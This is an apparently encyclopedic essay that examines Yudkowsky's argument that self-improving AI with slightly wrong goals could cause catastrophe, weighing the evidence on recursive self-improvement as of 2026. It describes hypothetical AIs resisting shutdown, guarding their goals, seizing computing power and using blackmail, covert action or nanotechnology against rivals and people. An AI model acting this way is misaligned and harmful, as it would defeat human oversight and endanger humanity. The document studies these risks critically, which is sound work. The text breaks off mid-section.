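# Self-improving AI, slightly wrong goals and molecular nanotechnology: an argument for catastrophe and its evidence

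## The argument and where it came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed an argument in the 2000s that he still makes today. It runs roughly as follows. People may build an AI that is good enough at AI research to improve its own design. Each improved version would be better at the research than the last, and enough improvements could take the system far past human ability. Nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goals that people would want it to have, and a small mistake would be enough to cause a catastrophe, because a very capable system would pursue the mistaken goal very effectively. The system could invent ways of acting on the physical world quickly and without human hands. Yudkowsky's usual example is molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing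 in which molecule-sized machines build things to atomic precision. By the time people understood what had gone wrong, they would be unable to fix it.

Set out as premises:

1. An AI that improves AI could become far more capable than humanity.
2. Its goals will probably be at least slightly wrong, and slightly wrong is enough for disaster.
3. It could turn its intelligence into physical power that needs no human help, for instance through molecular nanotechnology.
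4. People could not stop or correct it in time.

The conclusion is that building such an AI before anyone knows how to get its goals right would probably end in catastrophe for humanity, and quite possibly in extinction.

The numbered premises are a reconstruction of an argument that Yudkowsky (2008) spread over a dozen sections of a book chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. Numbering them makes it easier to see which step an objection applies to. All four have to hold, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41 per cent. But the premises depend on one another, since the further an AI gets under premise 1, the easier premises 3 and 4 are to satisfy. Premise 3 also allows several routes to physical power, so a proof that nanotechnology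 cannot work would rule out only one of them.

### The notions in the premises

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done. Persuasion, strategy and understanding other people count as much as mathematics. Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft of the chapter, complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein when they should think of humans compared with mice or lizards. He wrote that, on the range from amoeba to human, the distance from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot. A system might move beyond the human range through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI and the improved AI makes the next improvement. The process is an intelligence explosion if each gain comes faster than the last for long enough to far exceed human ability.

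A system has a goal, in the sense that matters here, when it steers events towards one kind of outcome from many different starting points. An AI can do this without desires or an inner life. *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, a Korean translation of the same draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) hosted by MIRI, gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict a single turn, but you can predict where the car will end up, and you would predict the same if the friend lived on the other side of town.

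Such a system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or humanity would not endorse. It is slightly misaligned when the error in its goals is small, whatever the size of the resulting harm. Yudkowsky expects small errors to cause great harm because of the fragility of value, the claim that leaving out or distorting one part of human values can destroy most of the worth of an optimised future.

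In this argument, an AI's capabilities do not determine its goals. Yudkowsky's draft uses a joke to illustrate the mistake of assuming they do: a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning gives no reason why the system would bake one. Yudkowsky pointed out that pessimists make the same mistake when they go straight from "it could wipe out humanity" to "it would".

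Instrumental convergence is supposed to fill that gap. It is the claim that very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Omohundro made an early case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the idea in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. The shared intermediate goals he listed were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

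The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky illustrated the mechanism with a system whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. More computers make a proof likelier, so the system has a reason to acquire computers, and then the materials and energy to build more of them. It also has a reason to resist shutdown, which makes a proof less likely. If, for example, the chance of a proof is 60 per cent if the system keeps running and 5 per cent if somebody switches it off, it has a reason to resist whenever resisting lowers that chance by less than 55 percentage points. The system also has a reason to guard the goal itself. Yudkowsky compared this to refusing a pill that would make him enjoy murder, because at present he does not want people to die. The system could do all this without hostility towards people, who matter to the outcome only because they own things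 it could use and can reach the switch.

Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so careful design might remove them. The reasoning also does not apply to every goal. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible, though few developers would set out to build such a thing. Mark Waser, another AI researcher, went further in 2008 and argued that intelligent systems tend towards ethical behaviour, so that greater ability would tend to make them safer. This would have to hold for nearly all goal-directed systems, which is hard to reconcile with the Riemann example, because a system with no concern for people gains nothing by being ethical once it no longer needs their cooperation. More seriously, the whole derivation applies to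 systems that choose their actions for long-run consequences, and it does not establish that training produces such systems.

The remaining idea is molecular nanotechnology (MNT), also known as atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed technology in which programmable molecular machines would build products to atomic precision. Nobody has built such a system. It is both attractive and alarming because its machines might also build more machines like themselves.

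### From Good's machine to the book of 2025

Premise 1 is the oldest part of the argument. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later writers date to 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about it. He opens the paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Premise 2 is in effect that no one can take this condition for granted.

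Good's standard was also lower than the argument needs. A machine that outthinks any single person is not necessarily stronger than several billion people with armies and power stations. Premise 1 needs the stronger definition given by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both then at MIRI, in which an intelligence explosion leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole".

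The physical side of the argument came from a different source, K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who brought the idea of molecular manufacturing to a wide public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He also warned there that both of the argument's technologies, replicating molecular machines and thinking machines, threatened people and life on Earth through accidents and through use by states. He worried mainly that people would misuse these machines or fail to contain them.

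Yudkowsky joined the two in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. In the draft, dated 31 August 2006, he remarked that as of January that year he could find no major works on the subject to cite. Oxford published the book in 2008, the same year Omohundro's paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky meant the "positive" in the chapter's title seriously. He thought that an AI with the right goals and molecular nanotechnology could eliminate disease in general, including cancer, and he wanted people who worried about other global risks to see AI as a possible remedy.

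A small literature followed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarized the case for newcomers, starting from Good. By 2014 the argument was prominent enough that *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) included Omohundro's drives among the five famous predictions it examined, alongside the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field of AI got its name. In the same year Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the argument its most systematic form and took it to readers well outside the field. Bostrom added the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project or system to achieve complete world domination.

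In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. The 2006 argument was about machines of unknown design, but the book's version of premise 2 rests on how companies now make AI. Developers train these systems on data without designing their inner workings, so they cannot simply write in the goals they want.

Other writers accept much of premise 1 but consider a broader range of risks and are less fatalistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list AI takeover as one of several "grand challenges", along with highly destructive technologies, the concentration of power and the lock-in of values. Their main comparison is to a century of progress in a decade. Even at that speed, there would be time for laws, tests and second attempts, so premise 4 is much harder to defend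 over a decade than over the weeks that Yudkowsky had in mind in 2006.

### Rapid infrastructure

The argument for how an AI could turn thinking into physical power begins with its speed. Yudkowsky noted that nerve signals travel at no more than about 150 metres a second and that each synaptic operation gives off about 15,000 attojoules of heat. The thermodynamic minimum for an irreversible computing step at room temperature is about 0.003 attojoules per bit. He inferred from this that it is physically possible for a human-like mind to run a million times faster than a brain, which would let it do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

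Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to answer the objection that a fast AI would still have to wait for slow physical equipment. He imagined human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through a robot arm that moves a few millionths of a metre per second. People there would put all their ingenuity into finding the shortest way to build faster arms outside. The slowness is a feature of present-day equipment, since molecules react in far less than a billionth of a second, and Drexler had analysed designs for molecular manipulators that perform more than a million mechanical operations a second.

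The boxed civilisation wants what Yudkowsky calls rapid infrastructure, the means to act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. MNT would provide this because its basic operations are fast and its parts are atoms, which are precise, identical and available everywhere, so machines made of them could copy themselves and grow exponentially. He sketched one path to it, which goes from protein design through mail-order laboratories to nanotechnology in about a week, and said it was only what he himself could think of. He wrote that an AI with rapid infrastructure would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure, because it could rearrange matter to suit its goal, including the matter that people are made of.

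This definition is based on function, so anything that lets an AI act widely and fast without people would count. Yudkowsky repeatedly wrote "molecular nanotechnology or other rapid infrastructure". The speed figures show that physics allows thought to run faster than a brain, but they don't show that laboratory work can also be sped up. A mind that did some 19,000 years of thinking in a week would still have only a week's worth of experimental results.

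### The first-mover effect

If one system can get that far ahead, the outcome for intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to pass some key threshold. Yudkowsky called this the first-mover effect. It assumes that the first AI past the threshold could wipe out humanity if its goals were bad, and that an AI with good goals could keep any later hostile AI from arising or doing harm, or find some other way to secure the future.

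He gave three examples, each with a different threshold. In the first, an AI's self-improvement passes a critical point, and it reaches superintelligence within weeks, before its rivals. In the second, two AIs are in a close race. AI-1 solves protein folding three days before AI-2, reaches nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses its fast manipulators to shut AI-2 down. In the third, one AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, leaves none for anyone else, and deals with competing projects by economic dominance, covert action, blackmail or social manipulation. Only the second example depends on nanotechnology, so even in 2006 the effect did not require it.

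The nuclear age suggests that most technological leads, let alone one this short, are not decisive. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The United States therefore had a four-year monopoly, but it did not disarm the Soviet Union. Shulman (2011), writing at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), answered this objection by measuring leads in generations of technology. In an intelligence explosion, a rival only months behind might be many generations behind, and a lead that large is much more likely than a single-generation lead to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed opponent. The reply works, but it depends entirely on premise 1. If AI progress is merely fast, a lead of months gives about the same advantage as it usually has, and that advantage often shrinks, as it did when Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped to close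 the first nuclear gap.

The right strategy depends on whether there is a first-mover effect. If no single AI can do catastrophic damage and a well-behaved majority can hold a bad minority in check, people can learn from failures, pass laws and punish carelessness. Yudkowsky thought this was the comfortable case and probably not the real one. If there is a first-mover effect, somebody has to get the goals right on the first attempt, before anyone else builds a powerful AI to a lower standard.

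### Absolute power as a design assumption

The chapter becomes less specific when it turns to what a superintelligence could do. Yudkowsky grouped the possible comparisons into three kinds. The first treats the AI as a human genius, who patents inventions and leads political blocs. The second treats it as a more advanced civilisation, with nanotechnology and starships. The third, which he preferred, is a comparison between species. To a wolf, a gun might as well be magic, because the wolf cannot understand what it is or how anyone came to make it. He admitted that this comparison is useless for detailed stories, and he warned that each detail added to a scenario makes it sound more convincing but less probable in fact.

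Yudkowsky advised designers to treat absolute power as a conservative engineering assumption. They should suppose that the AI can do anything and ask whether it would then hurt people. If it would, the design is wrong, even if the system's current limits prevent the harm. He borrowed this reasoning from civil engineering, where a bridge that can carry heavy trucks can also carry cars, but the reverse isn't necessarily true. Under this rule, designers also may not base safety on monitoring the AI against its will, rewriting it without its consent, or keeping control of a button that dispenses its rewards, though Yudkowsky allowed these measures as extras.

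This is a good design rule, but it is not evidence of what any AI will be able to do, and readers on both sides have mistaken it for a forecast. The draft gives three reasons for assuming large jumps in intelligence: the assumption is the cautious one, nobody should build an AI without real understanding anyway, and large jumps are in his opinion quite likely. Only the last reason bears on premises 1 and 3, and he offered it as a judgement that he could not back with a precise calculation. A critic can therefore accept the rule and still reject the prediction. The rule also has a drawback. If nobody can build a system that passes the test, developers who go ahead anyway will depend on the monitoring and access limits that they are not supposed to trust under the test, and the quality of those safeguards will matter a great deal.

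Yudkowsky's chess comparison has a similar limit. He argues that a weak player can expect to lose to a master without foreseeing the master's moves, and that people can likewise expect an AI to beat them without knowing how. This reasoning works for chess because greater skill can win there, but in noughts and crosses a careful child can hold even a genius to a draw. Premise 3 requires the physical world to be more like chess, with strong moves still undiscovered, and the evidence for that has to come from chemistry and engineering.

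### Three dangers that people confuse

Much of the public discussion of nanotechnology has been about "grey goo", swarms of tiny machines that escape and consume the biosphere. This would be an accident in which somebody builds a replicator that can survive outdoors and loses control of it, and it multiplies because that is all it does. The machines are not intelligent, and the remedy is ordinary safe design, such as machines that cannot run without a special fuel or cannot copy themselves.

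A government or terrorist group that uses MNT as a weapon poses a different problem. Safe design does not solve it, because the machines work as their makers intend. Treaties, inspection, deterrence and defences might help, as they do with other weapons. A state that used an obedient AI to design its nanoweapons would pose the same kind of problem, because the goals would be human ones.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns an AI that directs MNT towards its own goals. Catastrophe would not require an accidental escape or a person who wishes harm, because the AI could have full control of the factories. Safety features that human engineers build into their machines offer little protection against a system that can design its own machines, and deterrence works only if people can threaten something the opponent values.

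Yudkowsky kept the three apart by supposing that the first two had been dealt with. In his scenario, a well-meaning international consortium develops MNT. It prevents accidental releases without much trouble and, with far more effort, sets up a worldwide defence against malicious replicators. It restricts the most powerful form of the technology and hands out safe building blocks instead. But enormously powerful computers are among the first, easiest and apparently safest things to make with MNT, and they come into general use. Somebody then uses them to build an AI by brute force, without understanding how it works, and its goals are wrong. He argued that computing power makes it easier to build an AI, but that there is no clear reason why it should make it easier to build one with the right goals. He would therefore have preferred the problem of an AI's goals to be solved before nanotechnology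 arrived.

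## Self-improvement and how fast it could compound

Premise 1 depends on AI improving AI. People use "self-improvement" for several different processes, which run at different speeds and hit different limits.

### Ways for AI to improve AI

A present-day AI system could rewrite its model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training sets, or the software around the model, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions. AI systems can already improve the surrounding software. Wang Lingyi (2026), in *递归自我改进*, a Chinese survey of the field up to late November, reports that a system called ELITE raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent without changing the underlying model. Weights are harder to edit. In an experiment called Self-Rewriting, a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights and improved for eight rounds in a row, gaining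 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen, but smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves.

Wang counts a change as self-improvement only if the system keeps it. A model that spends more computation on one problem may answer it better, but it is no better at the next one.

An AI can also help to build its successor, which is how most AI-assisted progress happens now. Models write code, run experiments and monitor training runs to help a company produce a better model. Each round takes months because the new model has to be trained. The successor is also a different system, so an AI trying to preserve its goals would face its own version of premise 2.

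A developer can also run many copies of a model. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that models were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, while the hardware for running them grew about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would increase the number of "AI researchers" about 25-fold a year, compared with growth of about 4 per cent a year in human research effort. But copies duplicate one another's work, so twice as many researchers produce less than twice the progress, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

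In the simplest case, an AI only becomes faster. It has the same ideas sooner but still has to wait for its experiments to finish.

People confuse these processes when they claim that recursive self-improvement has begun. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for research that needs no people. Feedback in the weakest sense already exists. Premise 1 needs feedback strong enough, for long enough, to take AI far past human ability.

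### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the chain reaction

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Both expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously. Yudkowsky thought a single system might improve itself and far surpass all others, while Hanson expected growth to be spread across the economy, with many developers and firms improving together.

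In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the disagreement into a question about returns, meaning how much better an AI gets at thinking when it works on improving its own thinking. He compared this to k in nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

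In the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last. The reaction doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late. With the same multiplication from prompt neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on the length of each cycle as well as the return per cycle. Similarly, an AI that can improve its software in an afternoon could compound its gains faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory, even if both get the same return on their effort.

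Yudkowsky described three cases. In the "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more thinking, and the process soon stalls. In the "combustion", AI joins the world economy and growth speeds up gradually, because no single agent contributes more than a tiny share of progress in computer science. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. Hanson still expected fast growth, and had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. In the "explosion", one AI gets a high return on short cycles of self-improvement, such as rewriting its software or buying or stealing computers, and is far ahead before it needs any new factories.

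Yudkowsky based his case for an intelligence explosion partly on evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had apparently not become exponentially harder to find. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is weak evidence about how hard machine-learning research becomes above the human level. His other argument is better. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but people could never use those gains to make their brains larger or faster. An AI could do the equivalent, so human economic history may be a poor guide to its growth.

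Hanson's side answers that much of the growth in human ability came from trade, writing and the division of labour, and that an AI developer depends on these too, since it buys its chips from others and borrows published ideas. His argument is weakest where it assumes that each agent is small, because a company that runs tens of thousands of AI researchers on its own computers is not a small part of AI research.

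### Returns to research

A simple model makes the dispute more precise. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort (all research so far) doubles. Capability here means efficiency, so each doubling halves the computing power needed for the same performance. The model assumes that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its software capability.

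To double capability, cumulative research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the researchers also become twice as fast with each doubling of capability, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes 4 months, the model gives these results:

| r | Each doubling takes | Time to a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) | Time for all further doublings together |
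|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | about 18 years | no limit |
| 1.0 | the same time | 40 months | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | about 25 months | about 37 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 times as long | about 13 months | about 14 months |

The dividing line is r = 1. Above it, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times add up to a finite total. At r = 1.2, the total is 4 / (1 − 0.89), or about 37 months using the unrounded ratio. Below r = 1, AI still does all the research and still improves, but progress slows. The line matters less in the short run, because a thousandfold gain would be startling whether it took 25 months (r = 1.2) or 40 months (r = 1).

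No real software becomes infinitely efficient after 37 months, so the model has to fail before then. Most obviously, it leaves out delays that thinking cannot shorten. At r = 1.2 the twentieth doubling would take about two weeks, which is not long to train and test a large model. The model also ignores any shortage of computers, and it treats r as fixed although software must approach some physical limit on what a given machine can do. An intelligence explosion therefore needs r to stay above 1 for enough doublings, and nobody knows how many are enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grew between 100,000-fold and a millionfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. A thousandfold gain would be three of the five or six factors of ten in that step.

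### Benthall's objection

Sebastian Benthall, then at Berkeley, argued in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) that improvement would become too hard for an intelligence explosion to happen. He started from Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. But if recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. In the model above, Benthall's case is r = 0.5, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

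Benthall then argued that recalcitrance is high for prediction, which most other skills depend on. He treated the AI as an ideal statistical reasoner and considered four ways it might predict better. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations were perfect. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could not sensibly choose better starting assumptions, because it would have no grounds for choosing without data. It could gather better data, but only by interacting with the outside world.

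The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but they seem to have been a long way off when Benthall wrote. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 on a standard measure 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Benthall's point about starting assumptions applies more to a lone reasoner than to a research programme. Human developers change a model's design, test the result and keep what works, and an AI that designs its successor could do the same. His strongest point is about data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what looks like progress in algorithms is progress in data. If he is right, an AI could improve itself less through programming alone than the 700-fold figure suggests. Benthall did not think his argument was decisive.

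### What r might be, and whether computers run short

Ideas usually get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more researchers. They also cite work on software that shows the same pattern when AI's own contribution is left out, including a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, the research group where MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper. These findings don't rule out an explosion, because an explosion would depend on AI's contribution. With r at 0.7, progress would also die away under a fixed number of human researchers, and much faster than it does when the researchers themselves improve.

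One can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues used a common estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and assumed that research inputs do too, which puts r exactly at the threshold of 1. But they also list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5 times a year for small-scale training to 10 times a year for the whole process of making a model. With the same growth in inputs, r would be between about 0.4 and 2.1, so we can't tell from the published data whether software progress would speed up or slow down once AI did all the research.

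Researchers also disagree about how much a shortage of compute, the computing power that research runs on, would slow self-improvement. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If a developer gained a million brilliant researchers but no extra compute, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

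How bad this would be depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, thinking and compute substitute for each other easily, so a shortage of computers need not stop an explosion. In the alternative model, experiments have to grow with the largest AI models to be useful, and extra thinking is worth almost nothing without extra compute. The data do not show which model is right.

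Many forecasters assume something in between. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a formula for research in general in which a thousandfold increase in thinking, with the same equipment, would raise total research effort about 126-fold. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate implies almost no increase.

Better algorithms may need large computers to be of much use. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been much faster for large models than for small ones. If this pattern always holds, an AI that invented better algorithms would still have to wait for the computers to use them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers looked for methods that use more compute because they could count on compute growing. With a fixed stock of computers, developers or their AIs might look for methods that don't depend on more compute.

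The remaining human work could also slow progress. If AI did 90 per cent of a research project instantly and people did the other 10 per cent at their old speed, the project would go only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates gains that make AI labour cheaper from gains that let AI take over tasks only people could do. Cheaper AI labour does not help with the 10 per cent. Some research work is also harder to improve than the rest. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to an apple-picking robot that reaches only the low fruit. Such agents may save a great deal of labour early on and very little later, so a spurt of progress could end without an intelligence explosion.

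### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress has reached "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning it would keep speeding up even if staff and compute stopped growing. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With r at about 1, the loop would sustain itself only if those points doubled the research effort, so each point would have to raise research productivity by roughly 15 per cent.

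In February 2025, when the AI company Anthropic released its coding agent, the effect of AI on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points, and its staff said in a survey that the latest one made them four times as productive. This was the best evidence available, and it suggested a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.

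Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR, in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, cited its own evidence that people answer such surveys inaccurately. But the threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, the loop needs only about 7 per cent per point, so 9 per cent would be enough. The calculation also averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising. They concluded that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining but might soon become so.

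### What companies and evaluators measured in 2026

Anthropic has published an R&D Automation Index that directly measures how much of its AI research is done by AI, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. No area of the work had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

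These figures all come from Anthropic, which compiled the index from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to judge AI-generated work. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. AI could lead every routine task in a laboratory while a few hard decisions still limited the pace of progress.

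OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, focus more on which tasks its agents can complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer to one version of the question was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large gain, but well short of the fourfold one that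 Anthropic's staff reported.

Outside tests have trouble keeping up with new models. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. If the test tasks are too short, they cannot show whether growth in the time horizon has sped up.

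METR then tried to measure the speed-up from inside Anthropic. The company had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, and it let METR check. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and data on how the company trains its AI, and interviewing people who build the models. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI.

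Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times. If AI accounted for four-fifths of that increase, its own contribution would be about 1.7 times, just below Anthropic's threshold. METR's range is so wide that Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold or may still be far from it. METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training a model.

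The speed-up in the research itself may be larger than the headline figure. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI help does not directly give a company more chips, so a doubling of overall progress implies much more than a doubling of research progress. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's earlier trends, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold. If compute kept growing at that rate, doubling overall progress would require efficiency to improve about 40-fold a year, which is more than three times the old rate on a logarithmic scale.

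Outsiders cannot check much of this. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to sell shares gains if people believe its product improves itself. The redactions could also be meant to keep rivals from copying Anthropic's methods. Either way, readers have to trust METR on the 80 per cent figure.

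Even if the figures are right, they do not show an intelligence explosion. The plot of Anthropic's test scores became about twice as steep around October 2025, but a single large improvement in coding agents could have caused that. In an explosion, the line would keep getting steeper. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model much like Yudkowsky's k to argue that fast progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before progress visibly speeds up. The next few generations of models should be more informative than the last one, especially if their gains grow faster than the budgets used to build them.

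Mowshowitz (2026) draws a more alarming conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The lack of a visible bottleneck is some evidence for his view, but Anthropic was adding computers throughout the period. A shortage of compute would show up most clearly if research sped up but the supply of computers did not, and nobody has yet run that experiment.

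### Far ahead of people, or far ahead of everyone

As stated, premise 1 requires only that AI becomes far more capable than humanity, which could happen without r above 1. The century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe comes mostly from existing trends, in which more compute and better algorithms supply ever more artificial researchers. Slower progress would still take AI past human ability if it continued for long enough. The 2026 measurements make this version of the premise more believable, but they cover AI research and other easily tested work, and skill there may not carry over to everything else a superintelligence would have to do well.

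Yudkowsky's first-mover effect also requires a sudden lead over other AIs. In the returns model, whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on r. If two developers follow the same path three months apart, and the first doubling takes 4 months, the leader starts out about 1.7 times as capable. At r = 1.2, its advantage grows to about 4 times by its tenth doubling and about 37 times by its twentieth. At r = 0.7, its advantage shrinks to about 15 per cent by the fifth doubling. Any sharing of ideas, through publications, departing staff or theft, would narrow the gap.

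In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that AI was doing more of their research, which looks more like Hanson's shared growth than like one system getting far ahead of the others. That could change if r is above 1 and one company gains a large lead. If it doesn't change, premise 4 becomes harder to defend, because other AIs could help people restrain a dangerous one, unless their goals have the same faults.

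## When a slightly wrong goal leads to a very bad outcome

The worry behind premise 2 is older than the field of AI safety. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire", as Gabriel and Ghazavi recount in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021). Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that in such a machine a nearly right purpose could be just as bad as a badly wrong one. Whether this is true depends on what kind of error the developers make and how hard the AI pursues its goal. It also depends on whether people can still interfere, because an error they can correct need not be a disaster.

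### Four ways to be slightly wrong

An AI might have all the right values but weigh them wrongly. For instance, it could care about both freedom and safety but give safety a little more weight than people would.

It might also lack one value completely. To the developers this could look like a small slip, one forgotten item on a long list.

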